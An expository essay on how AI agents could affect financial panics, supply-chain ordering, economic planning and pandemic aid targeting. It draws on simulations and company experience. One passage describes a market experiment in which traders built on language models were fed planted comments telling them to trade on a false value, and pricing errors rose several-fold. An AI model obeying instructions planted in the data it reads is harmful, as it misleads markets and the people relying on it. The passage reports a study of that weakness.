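In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada use game theory to examine how each institution's choice depends on what the others do. After a shock, an institution can run, or it can stay by leaving its money in place or even buying what others are selling. Running is the right choice only if a crisis follows, and a crisis will follow if enough institutions run.

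A simplified version with the bank above shows how this works. Give running a payoff of zero. A lender that stays bears a cost c, and receives b if the bank survives. Staying is therefore worthwhile if:

chance that the bank survives × b > c

If the cost (c) is 3 and the benefit (b) is 10, a lender should stay if it thinks the chance of survival is above c/b, or 30 percent.

That chance depends on how many others run. The bank fails if more than 38 percent of its lenders leave. Each lender has only its own, slightly different estimate of that figure, and runs if the estimate is below some cut-off. A lender whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off knows that the others have similar estimates, but not how many of those are below the cut-off, so it considers every possible share of them running equally likely. It therefore believes the bank's chance of survival equals its own estimate, so an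 estimate of 38 percent would mean a 38 percent chance. A lender at the cut-off must also be indifferent between staying and running, so the cut-off equals c/b, which is 30 percent here. The bank can withstand the loss of 38 percent of its lenders, which is above the cut-off, so they stay.

In a slow run, a lender that stays at first can still leave a day later and recover most of its money. If the other lenders' systems can withdraw in minutes, a lender that waits loses more. If that raises c from 3 to 5, the cut-off becomes 50 percent, and the lenders run even though the bank and its bonds have not changed.

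If all the lenders buy the same model and feed it the same data, they arrive at the same estimate, and each knows that the others have it too. This removes the uncertainty that produced a single cut-off. Each lender's best choice is then to do what it expects the others to do, so if everyone expects a run, running is best even when the bank could withstand the loss of 80 percent of its lenders. A small event that changes expectations, such as a drop in the bond price, can be enough to switch the outcome.

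Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, conclude that AI will calm small shocks and amplify large ones. When AI systems predict that a shock will pass, they hold their positions or buy faster than people would. When they predict a crisis, each tries to exit before the others, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The systems don't need to communicate, because each can draw conclusions from the others' sales. Supervisors who watch only day-to-day volatility would see it fall and might think the financial system had become safer.

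The model shows how AI could make a panic worse, but not how likely that is, which depends largely on whether the AI systems banks actually use would act alike.

### Whether financial agents act alike

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes simulated bank runs with language-model agents. Fifteen agents had deposits in a bank that would survive if they left their money there for twelve rounds. Each round, they saw the bank's overall position from the previous round and gave a probability of withdrawing. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77 percent of trials. In a second simulation, eight creditors decided whether to renew their loans to a company, and 83 percent of trials ended in default, nearly always before the company's first assets had matured.

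Four of the seven models lost the bank every time, while the DeepSeek model saved it in all five attempts. But it lost the company all five times in the second simulation, so success in one kind of panic did not carry over to another.

These failure rates are not estimates for real banks. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was likely without coordination. Every depositor in a simulation used the same model, and there was no central bank. The method of withdrawal also made bank runs more likely, because an agent that gives a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in each of twelve rounds has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at least once. The study did not compare the models with human depositors.

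When depositors in the game could form a coalition whose members agreed to keep their money in the bank, failures fell from 77 to 26 percent. Early agreement helped most because it changed what agents expected of each other, since those who had not joined could see that much of the money was staying.

Other experiments found that language models follow the crowd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes work by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. However, agents that never copy each other can still act alike if they reason the same way from the same data.

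Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured that kind of similarity in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a bank can't assume that changing supplier will give it an independent view.

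If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, and σ² is the variance of the remaining part for a single agent, then:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 however many they combined, about what two independent agents would achieve. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Some of the correlation may not be error, however, because the scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, and the models may have shared a reasonable response to those.

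In a simulated market, this similarity was useful when the shared information was right. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as Ross and colleagues added more language-model traders. They then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test measured whether the agents followed instructions as well as how they judged the information.

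All of this evidence comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had measured herding in live trading by AI agents. There is even less evidence on bank treasuries, the departments that manage a bank's cash, although Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), list them among the largest users of AI in banks.

In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that agents with similar models and goals could send or hold back payments at the same times, which would raise the demand for cash during the day and delay settlement. They propose that agents plan payments, while fixed rules authorise and settle them. They also point out that requiring human approval can delay payments and worsen a cash shortage. Their note is conceptual and contains no experiment of its own.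 It cites the Bank for International Settlements, which published Aldasoro and Desai's work, for the claim that agents can manage liquidity independently. That work gave hypothetical prompts to a single agent, which doesn't establish the claim.

### Lending without waiting for a committee

Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will respond too slowly if private AI systems can withdraw funds within minutes. They also think this slowness makes a run more likely, because a system that predicts no timely rescue has more reason to withdraw early. They recommend that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of banks. A supervisor's system could query each bank's system for its response to a fall in bond prices, add up the responses, and repeat the query with the resulting sales included. This could reveal a coming rush to sell without the banks handing over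 their data.

The answers would be useful only if they matched what the banks' systems did under stress. A bank has an incentive to connect a system that always answers that it will stay, and even an honest answer may prove wrong in conditions the system has never encountered.

The most ambitious proposal is emergency lending that starts automatically. In one version, banks get access to central bank cash as soon as a market indicator crosses a set threshold. In the other, the central bank's AI system tests possible responses through its links to private systems and carries out the best one, perhaps with a person supervising.

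Suppose the central bank would automatically lend the bank in the example 80 for every 100 that its bonds are due to pay. The 20 percent margin, known as a haircut, protects the central bank if the bonds pay less. The bank could then borrow 76 and repay 86 percent of its lenders without selling a bond. Its lenders would have much less reason to run, so the central bank might never have to lend anything.

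The facility also creates moral hazard, which is the temptation to take more risk when a rescue is expected. On the same figures, a bank without the facility that put its 10 of cash into bonds would fail after losing 28 percent of its lenders instead of 38. With the facility, it could still repay 84 percent of them by borrowing, compared with 86 if it kept the cash, so it would have little reason to hold cash. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest collateral requirements and haircuts agreed in advance. These protect the central bank from losses but don't make the bank hold more cash. A fee for using the facility or a separate minimum for cash would do more to encourage that.

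Haircuts also don't protect the lenders that stay. If the bonds turn out to pay 85 instead of 95, the bank was insolvent all along, but an automatic loan of 30 would still let the first 40 percent of lenders leave with all their money. The central bank would then take back its 30, leaving 55 for the remaining lenders, who were owed 60.

False triggers are likely because panics are rare. Danielsson describes banks as pursuing profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. Suppose a trigger catches every crisis day but also goes off by mistake on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days it would go off about 110 times, and only 10 would be real crises. False alarms may be tolerable for secured lending at a penalty rate, since a bank with enough cash has no reason to borrow. They would do more harm if traders took them as news that a crisis had begun. Danielsson discusses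 the same trade-off for private systems in a set of slides. A lower threshold for action catches more crises but can also make institutions exit the market together when there is no crisis.

Strategic behavior is harder to prevent. If lending starts when bond prices have fallen by 10 percent, a firm that wants the cash has a reason to keep selling when they are down 9 percent. Danielsson and Uthemann argue, however, in a column reposted by Naked Capitalism as *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), that a public threshold can discourage bad behavior. Once the central bank has committed to step in at a certain price, they argue, AI systems won't pursue strategies that are profitable only if the price falls further. They compare this to short-term interest rates, which stay near the announced level because traders know the central bank can enforce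 it.

That addresses the fear that prices will fall without limit, but not the risk that a firm will push the price down to the threshold and stop there. The comparison also works best for safe assets, which a central bank can accept in any quantity without much risk. Danielsson himself warns in his slides that AI is especially good at exploiting public, fixed rules, and a published trigger is such a rule.

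The AI-run version would be harder to game because its decisions would be less predictable, but Danielsson and Uthemann's other arguments count against it. They write that AI is least reliable in a crisis, when past data are a poor guide. Danielsson adds that authorities will probably use the same few models as the banks and so miss the same dangers. A simple threshold at least lets officials work out in advance how much they could lend and against what collateral.

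Others would leave more of the decision to people. Adrian (2026), in the IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, wants AI to support supervisors' judgment without replacing it, and recommends stress tests that include the speed of AI systems and their effects on each other. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) favors adapting existing tools such as capital and liquidity requirements. If the bank in the example had to hold 20 in cash instead of 10, it could lose 48 percent of its lenders before failing, up from 38 percent, and there would be no trigger for anyone to exploit. But it would lend less in ordinary years. The amount would also need revising, because the main international liquidity rule assumes that money drains out over 30 days. In a Systemic Risk Centre essay (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the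 rule will give enough protection once AI systems run bank treasuries.

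## Ordering and moving goods with AI agents

Firms in a supply chain react to each other's orders much as depositors in a bank run react to each other's withdrawals, but over weeks instead of hours. Most of the firms' mistakes are also easier to reverse. Perhaps for that reason, retailers and delivery companies have handed more decisions to software than central banks have, so there are results from real warehouses as well as from simulations.

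### How steady demand becomes unsteady orders

Suppose a shop forecasts its weekly demand by averaging its sales over the last five weeks. Every week it orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries on the way, up to two weeks of forecast sales. One week it sells 10 cases more than usual. It orders 10 extra cases to replace them, but the average has also risen by 2 and the two-week target by 4, so it orders 14 extra cases in all. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and the shop orders 4 fewer cases than usual. The supplier's orders swing from 14 cases above usual to 4 below, although customers only bought 10 extra cases once.

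If L is the number of weeks to cover and p the number of weeks in the average, the rule is:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier

When sales vary independently from week to week, the two terms give:

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived this expression as a lower bound, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock will order even more erratically. Simchi-Levi defines L as the delivery time plus one period in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. For the shop above, with L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12.

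If two more firms are added behind the shop, each using the same rule and seeing only the orders it receives, the ratios multiply, and the variance at the third stage is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times that of customer demand. If the shop shares its forecast of customer demand with both firms, the three values of L add up to 6 instead, and the ratio is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25, or about 6.3. Sharing the forecast therefore removes about a third of the variance.

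Nobody in this chain panics or makes a mistake. Averaging over 20 weeks would cut the ratio at one stage to 1.22, but the shop would be slow to notice a real change in demand. People usually do worse than the formula. In experiments published in 1989, John Sterman found that players kept ordering more because they paid too little attention to goods already on order.

### Language models in the Beer Game

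Sterman's experiments used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which in the standard game is 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 from then on.

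Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents. For comparison they used games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students, whose teams averaged a total cost of 3,207 over 20 weeks. In the best setup, which used a small open-weight Qwen model, the agents averaged 652, or 80 percent less. They could see current customer demand and had a cap on their spending. (The text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the results table lists Qwen2.5 3B.)

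A few disastrous games raise the student average, even after the researchers dropped one with a cost of 208,920. The median student cost was 1,735. The best setup's average cost was 62 percent lower than that, and slightly lower than the 695.5 of the best single student game. Without any help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a cost of 2,142, a third less than the student average but more than the median. The older GPT-4o mini's cost was more than twice the student average.

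Some of the success may be due to memorization. The sample prompt identified the task as the Beer Distribution Game, and textbooks have described that game and its jump in demand for decades.

Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier article on the project, describes these failures as answers in the wrong format rather than forbidden orders. They would still matter in a warehouse, because the ordering system has to do something when no valid order arrives. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a similar simulation with small models, the software at first treated every failed call as an order for zero units. One model failed on 22 of its 288 decisions, which made its supply chain look more erratic. Excluding such failures, each model broke the rules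 at most 7 times in 288 decisions, nearly always by ordering more than the company could pay for.

### The same game with different results

Long and colleagues ran each setup 30 times. The agents' orders differed from run to run even with identical demand and prompts, and the differences grew over time and from the retailer to the factory. The researchers call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

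Their mathematical model explains the growth. Suppose each firm's target stock varies at random from week to week, with variance σ². A target that is too high by chance raises this week's order, and correcting it lowers the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² even if demand is constant. Each firm further up the chain multiplies the variance it receives by at least some factor Γ, then adds its own 2σ²:

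variance at stage k ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + … + Γ^(k−1))

If Γ is 2, the lower bounds for the four firms are 2σ², 6σ², 14σ² and 30σ².

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and neither reduced the instability. They attribute this to the model's lack of a sound ordering policy. It overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected deliveries on the way, and a majority vote repeats such errors.

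Two other remedies worked better. One was a cap that limited spending to twice total customer demand. The other was to train the Qwen model further by reinforcement learning on simulated games with varied demand. In 25-week games, which cost more than the 20-week ones, the results were:

| Agents | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
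| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen with the spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen after further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap is easy to apply and works with any model, but the researchers had to know total demand to set it. A firm has to guess that figure, and a cap based on an ordinary year could block the orders the firm needs most in a crisis.

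The training worked only when one shared model learned from all four positions. When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on the costs of its own position, the supply chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms would find the shared model hard to copy because they would have to pool their cost data.

*Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between one firm's costs and those of the whole supply chain. When the researchers gave one upstream firm a stronger reasoning model than the others, that firm's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. Costs were lowest when every firm had the stronger model and shared information.

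It may not be necessary for all firms to share information. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), orders became about as steady when only two neighbouring firms exchanged information as when all four did. However, the study compared the variance of orders, and steadier orders do not always mean lower costs. Long and colleagues found that the benefit depends on which data firms share. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model they tested, by 7 to 38 percent. Sharing data on inventories and deliveries on the way helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

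### Better than people, worse than a formula

Students are a weak benchmark, because a firm can also automate its orders with a formula. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four recent models in a similar supply chain without mentioning the Beer Game. They compared the models with a simple rule that orders enough each day to bring stock and incoming goods up to a fixed target. In normal weather, all four models incurred lower costs than a formula that imitates human players, which incurred 1,284, but none beat the simple rule.

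The researchers then added a typhoon that might close the importer's port for three days. On day 11 the agents received a warning with a 50 percent chance of closure, and on day 15 an update raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. The stated probabilities were correct. The language models should have had an advantage because they can read the warnings, which a fixed rule ignores unless someone programs a response.

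A three-day closure would hold up 12 units, so a 50 percent chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6. The best response Joo and colleagues found was to raise only the importer's target stock, by half the expected shortage. The language models mostly ordered far more. When the update pointed towards a closure, the chain run by Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 46.8 extra units, compared with 14 for a rule that covered the whole expected shortage.

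| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of the warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with a small buffer at the importer | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Even when the port closed, the warnings did not lower the average cost of any language-model chain. Most of the models also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which import nothing, and that drains the importer's stock just before its supply stops. The test used only ten sequences of customer demand, so the losses for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but both Claude chains did worse with the warnings on all ten. Joo and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

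Results like these need many repetitions, because a single trial could mislead a firm testing such a system. Amar replayed games with the same customer demand and the same model, GPT-6 Luna. In one case, order variance at the top of the chain was 8 times demand variance the first time and 134 times the second.

### What companies let software decide

Commercial systems mostly use forecasting models and optimisation instead of language models. For years, Amazon's software has forecast demand and placed orders with suppliers, work that its buyers used to do. Under a programme called "Hands Off the Wheel", Amazon pressed those buyers not to override the software's decisions.

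Amazon later tested a more ambitious system, which Dhruv Madeka and colleagues described in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). They built a simulator from the company's past sales and deliveries and used it to train a neural network to choose order quantities directly. In a trial on real products, the network held about 12 percent less stock than the existing system with no significant loss of revenue. The simulator can replay past demand against new orders because one retailer's order for one product hardly changes how many customers want it. This makes training on historical data easier for inventory than for monetary policy.

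Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used to give its buyers recommendations that they could ignore, then tried a system whose orders were final. Jiaxi Liu and colleagues reported in *AI vs. Human Buyers* (2023) that the algorithms reduced both stock levels and the share of products that ran out. When Chinese cities locked down, panic ordering by the human buyers caused a bullwhip effect, which the algorithms lessened.

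Walmart uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate terms with smaller suppliers, within limits that Walmart's buyers set. In a pilot with 89 suppliers in Canada, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of them and saved an average of 1.5 percent. The delivery company UPS plans its American drivers' routes with a program called ORION, which UPS estimates saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. Both tasks are narrow and give quick feedback, and mistakes have small consequences, such as a driver losing an hour to a bad route.

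Companies report their successes more readily than their failures, and few publish a randomised comparison. The evidence on AI in supply chains is still better than any available for automated monetary policy, because firms have let AI systems make real decisions and compared the results with those of their earlier methods.

### When the shelves emptied

In March 2020 shoppers in many countries bought several weeks' worth of household goods at once. If the shop described above applies its rule daily and sales jump from 20 packs a day to 100 for five days, it orders 1.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 132 packs a day. Sales then drop to 5 because customers' cupboards are full, and the rule gives 1.4 × 5 − 0.4 × 100 = −33, which means the shop should send packs back. A factory that had hired staff to meet the orders for 132 would now receive no orders.

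Empty shelves cause the opposite error. If customers want 100 packs a day but the shop has only 30 left, its records show sales of 30, then 0, then 0. A model that treats sales as demand calculates an average of 10 a day and orders less during the shortage than it did before. Retailers can correct for this by ignoring days when a product was out of stock, but only if their stock records are accurate, which is unlikely when shelves empty within hours.

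Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether an item would be on the shelf when a shopper arrived. The model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent in March 2020, because it had learned from several weeks of data in which toilet paper was nearly always available. The engineers had it rely on the last ten days or so instead, which made it quicker to react but gave it less data to learn from.

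*MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2020 that an Indian sauce supplier's automated reordering broke down when bulk orders arrived, because its forecasts no longer matched what was selling. The supplier needed help from consultants.

Other companies overrode their systems with blunt rules. Supermarkets limited how many packs each customer could buy. On 17 March Amazon stopped accepting most non-essential goods from outside sellers into its warehouses for about three weeks, to make room for medical supplies and household staples. The executives had changed the objective as well as the forecast, since a system trained to maximise sales or profit would not have ranked hand sanitiser above a more profitable toy.

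The swings continued under human judgment. Many retailers ordered heavily in 2021 to make up for shortages and late deliveries, and the goods arrived as spending patterns changed again. In May 2022 the American chain Target reported 43 percent more inventory than a year earlier, and it soon began cancelling orders and cutting prices. Together with Alibaba's experience, this makes it hard to treat people as the safe fallback, because they were better at recognising that priorities had changed but not clearly better at choosing quantities.

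### From a company's plan to an economy's

If software can coordinate a giant retailer's stock, perhaps it could coordinate a whole economy. Economists have debated central planning since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. He argued that without private ownership there would be no market for machines and raw materials, so planners would have no prices for comparing ways of making things. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. By the 1960s he thought computers could do this faster, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" in a passage quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*.

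The calculation itself is not hard. Suppose each unit of steel requires 0.5 units of energy, each unit of energy requires 0.2 units of steel, and people want 10 units of steel for final use:

steel = 10 + 0.2 × energy
energy = 0.5 × steel

The solution is about 11.1 units of steel and 5.6 of energy. A modern computer can solve the same kind of problem for a great many products.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection concerns where the 0.5 and the 0.2 come from. A furnace operator may know how to get by with 0.4 units of energy for a few weeks, though the furnace would then need more maintenance. Whether to do this depends on how scarce energy is elsewhere. In a market, the operator only needs to know that energy has become more expensive. A planner would need to know about the furnace, and much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that the operator could not fully write it down. It also goes out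 of date. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses this part of the argument, that a central planner has to react in time as well as collect the facts.

Chile tried computer-aided planning under President Salvador Allende. In Project Cybersyn, which began in 1971 under the British management theorist Stafford Beer, state-owned factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex. Software checked the figures for unusual changes and alerted the factory. If the factory did not solve the problem in time, the alert went to the next level of management. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find available trucks and direct essential supplies. The project's economic simulator was still experimental when the military coup of September 1973 ended the work.

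Cybersyn is weak evidence for either side. It ran for about two years during a political crisis, and its best-known success came from fast communication between people, not from optimisation. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, likewise describes it as a feedback system that left decisions to humans and did not show that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre.

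Fernández Salguero's own simulation shows how easily a test can favor one side. A computer planner scored an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a simulated market. But the planner, unlike the firms in the market, could use the full table of which industries supply which. In a typical run, about 41 percent of industries had no firms. The scoring also assumed that the planner would never violate anyone's rights. Fernández Salguero lists these flaws himself and concludes that the result does not show that planning is superior.

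Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, they write that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and can process far more of it than any manager. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its tills. In their model, if knowledge stays with local managers, those managers should own the equipment they use. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is more efficient whenever:

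λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which the yield of a manager's effort increases when headquarters directs all the equipment together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central control does better when coordination raises the yield by more than 60 percent. It may also do better below that threshold, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

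In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can flow the other way. Goldfarb's example is a restaurant franchise, where headquarters has much of the skill in marketing and supply. An owner whose AI system can forecast demand and manage stock may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of one organisation.

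Others argue that more intelligence could not solve the problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that planners could never collect enough data, and that AI cannot reliably predict systems whose parts influence each other, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). In a statement that DBx (2026) reposts from *The Wall Street Journal*, the AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek, saying that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not a lack of intelligence.

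A large firm's success at planning does not show that an economy could be run the same way, because the firm takes its most important numbers from markets. This is true even though Hayek's critics are probably right that sensors, tills and language models can now record much knowledge that used to be tacit. In the Beer Game, an extra case costs 0.50 if nobody needs it and saves 1.00 if somebody does, so it is worth stocking if the chance of needing it is above one third. A real retailer works out those two amounts from rents, interest rates, wholesale prices and the profit on a sale. Amazon's software doesn't have to work out whether a warehouse would be more useful as a hospital, because the rent already reflects what others would pay for the building.

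A planner for the whole economy would have to produce these numbers as well. Lange's trial and error could produce them for existing goods whose shortages are easy to see, but it gives little guidance on products that nobody has made yet. A planner would also have no competitors. When Target ordered too much, its shareholders lost money but customers could still shop elsewhere, whereas a mistake in a single national plan would affect every shop.

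Market prices don't account for pollution or the needs of people who can't pay, which is why governments allocated COVID-19 vaccines by other means. This supports planning for particular goods in particular circumstances. For ordinary goods, firms can get part of the benefit of coordination without a planner by sharing demand data, as in the fall from 9.5 to 6.3 in the three-stage chain. But firms can use the same channel to agree to raise prices. A keyword search found no proposals of side payments in Amar's simulation, but the agents had information that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to send each other money.

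## What pandemic relief algorithms did in 2020 and 2021

In the spring of 2020 governments had to decide within weeks who should get cash, loans and hospital funding, and that December they had to decide who should get a vaccine first. Officials used formulas, checklists and a few trained models. These tools were much simpler than the AI agents of 2026, but they helped allocate hundreds of billions of dollars, and researchers and auditors have since measured many of their mistakes. An exclusion error means refusing help to someone the scheme was meant for, and an inclusion error means giving help to someone it was not meant for. In every case below, people set the budget and the purpose, and used software only for narrower tasks such as ranking applicants or checking their documents.

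### Cash in Togo, targeted by phone records

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no register of household incomes when it went into lockdown, and its last census, in 2011, contained no information on wealth. On 8 April 2020 the government launched a cash programme called Novissi. People applied by entering a few details on a basic mobile phone, and the government used a voter register from late 2019 to check where they lived and what work they did. At first the programme paid $20 to $22.50 a month to about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital. The money also arrived by phone, so nobody had to meet an official.

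The government and the charity GiveDirectly next wanted to extend aid to the countryside, where occupation was a poor guide to need. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they built for this phase in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used satellite images to estimate poverty in each square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, then identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers there and estimated how poor each one was. The researchers trained a model to predict those estimates from phone records and used it to rank everyone else. Such records usually include how much data a person uses and when, and, for mobile money, the amount of each payment and both parties' balances, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). Applicants who qualified received five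 monthly payments, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

The budget covered 29 percent of people in the 100 cantons, so the test was how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would reach. For every 1,000 people, each method would choose 290 to pay. The phone model would reach about 136 of the poorest 290, or 47 percent, while missing the other 154 and paying 154 people who were better off. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger than cantons, would reach about 113. The table shows the share of the poorest 29 percent that each method would miss in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

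| Method | Rural programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Full registry, ranked by assets | 70% | 46% |
| Full registry, ranked by a poverty formula | no data | 37% |

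Aiken and colleagues report that, in relative terms, the phone model made between 4 percent (50 versus 52) and 21 percent (53 versus 67) fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods. It made between 9 percent (50 versus 46) and 35 percent (50 versus 37) more than a full registry would have, but Togo did not have one. These figures probably overstate how accurate a real registry would be, because the researchers calibrated the poverty formula perfectly to the survey, and a real formula gets less accurate as it ages.

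The two columns also use different measures of poverty. A phone interview is too short to record everything a household consumes, so the rural test used a formula that explains about 48 percent of the variation in consumption, and the phone model had been trained to predict that formula's output. The national test used consumption recorded in person, and the model's lead over the poorest-cantons rule fell from 14 points to 2. Aiken and colleagues give another reason for the difference. Location predicts poverty better across a whole country than among 100 similarly poor cantons, so phone data add less in the national test. Both explanations may be partly right.

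Poor people also missed out more because they never registered or had no phone history to score than because the model passed them over. Of every 100 voters in the eligible areas, about 40 tried to register, and 72 percent of those, or 29, succeeded, after four attempts on average. Some 27 percent of registrations had no matching phone history for the model to score, which leaves 21. If the model then picks 47 percent of the poor people among them, the programme reaches about 10 in 100. This calculation is rough because it treats the steps as independent, but on these figures even a perfect model would have reached only 21.

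An audit of the model could not detect most of this. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could only test it on households with phone records. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women had a phone, compared with 71 percent of men.

The results also depended on fresh data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of correct picks fell by 10 to 14 percent, which erased nearly all of the model's gain over geographic targeting. A government that continued to use the 2020 model would have had to pay for new surveys to keep that advantage.

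### Loans to keep workers on the payroll

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the US Congress created in March 2020, used a simple formula. A small firm could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll, and did not have to repay the loan if it spent the money on wages and a few other costs. Private lenders handled the applications, but they did not need an underwriting model like those described earlier because the government guaranteed every loan in full. They had to collect the borrower's declarations, check the payroll figures against the firm's documents and follow the usual rules against money laundering. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the programme, mainly checked that nobody borrowed twice.

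Lenders still decided whom to serve first, and the initial $349 billion ran out in 13 days. Automated lenders used software to take in applications and read payroll documents. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the effect of this automation on 4.2 million loans in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), predicting each owner's race from names and locations. Fintech lenders, the most automated group, made 17.4 percent of the loans but 53.6 percent of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5 percent of fintech loans and 3.3 percent of loans from small banks.

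Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have a fintech loan. Differences in loan size, location, industry and similar characteristics accounted for most of this gap, and adjusting for them reduced it to 12 points. One reason for the gap is the cost of handling small loans. The government paid lenders a fee of 5 percent on loans up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan earned $750 and a $300,000 loan earned $15,000. If an employee's work on each application costs $1,000, a bank loses money on the smaller loan, but software makes it profitable. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans and were more often in places with few bank branches.

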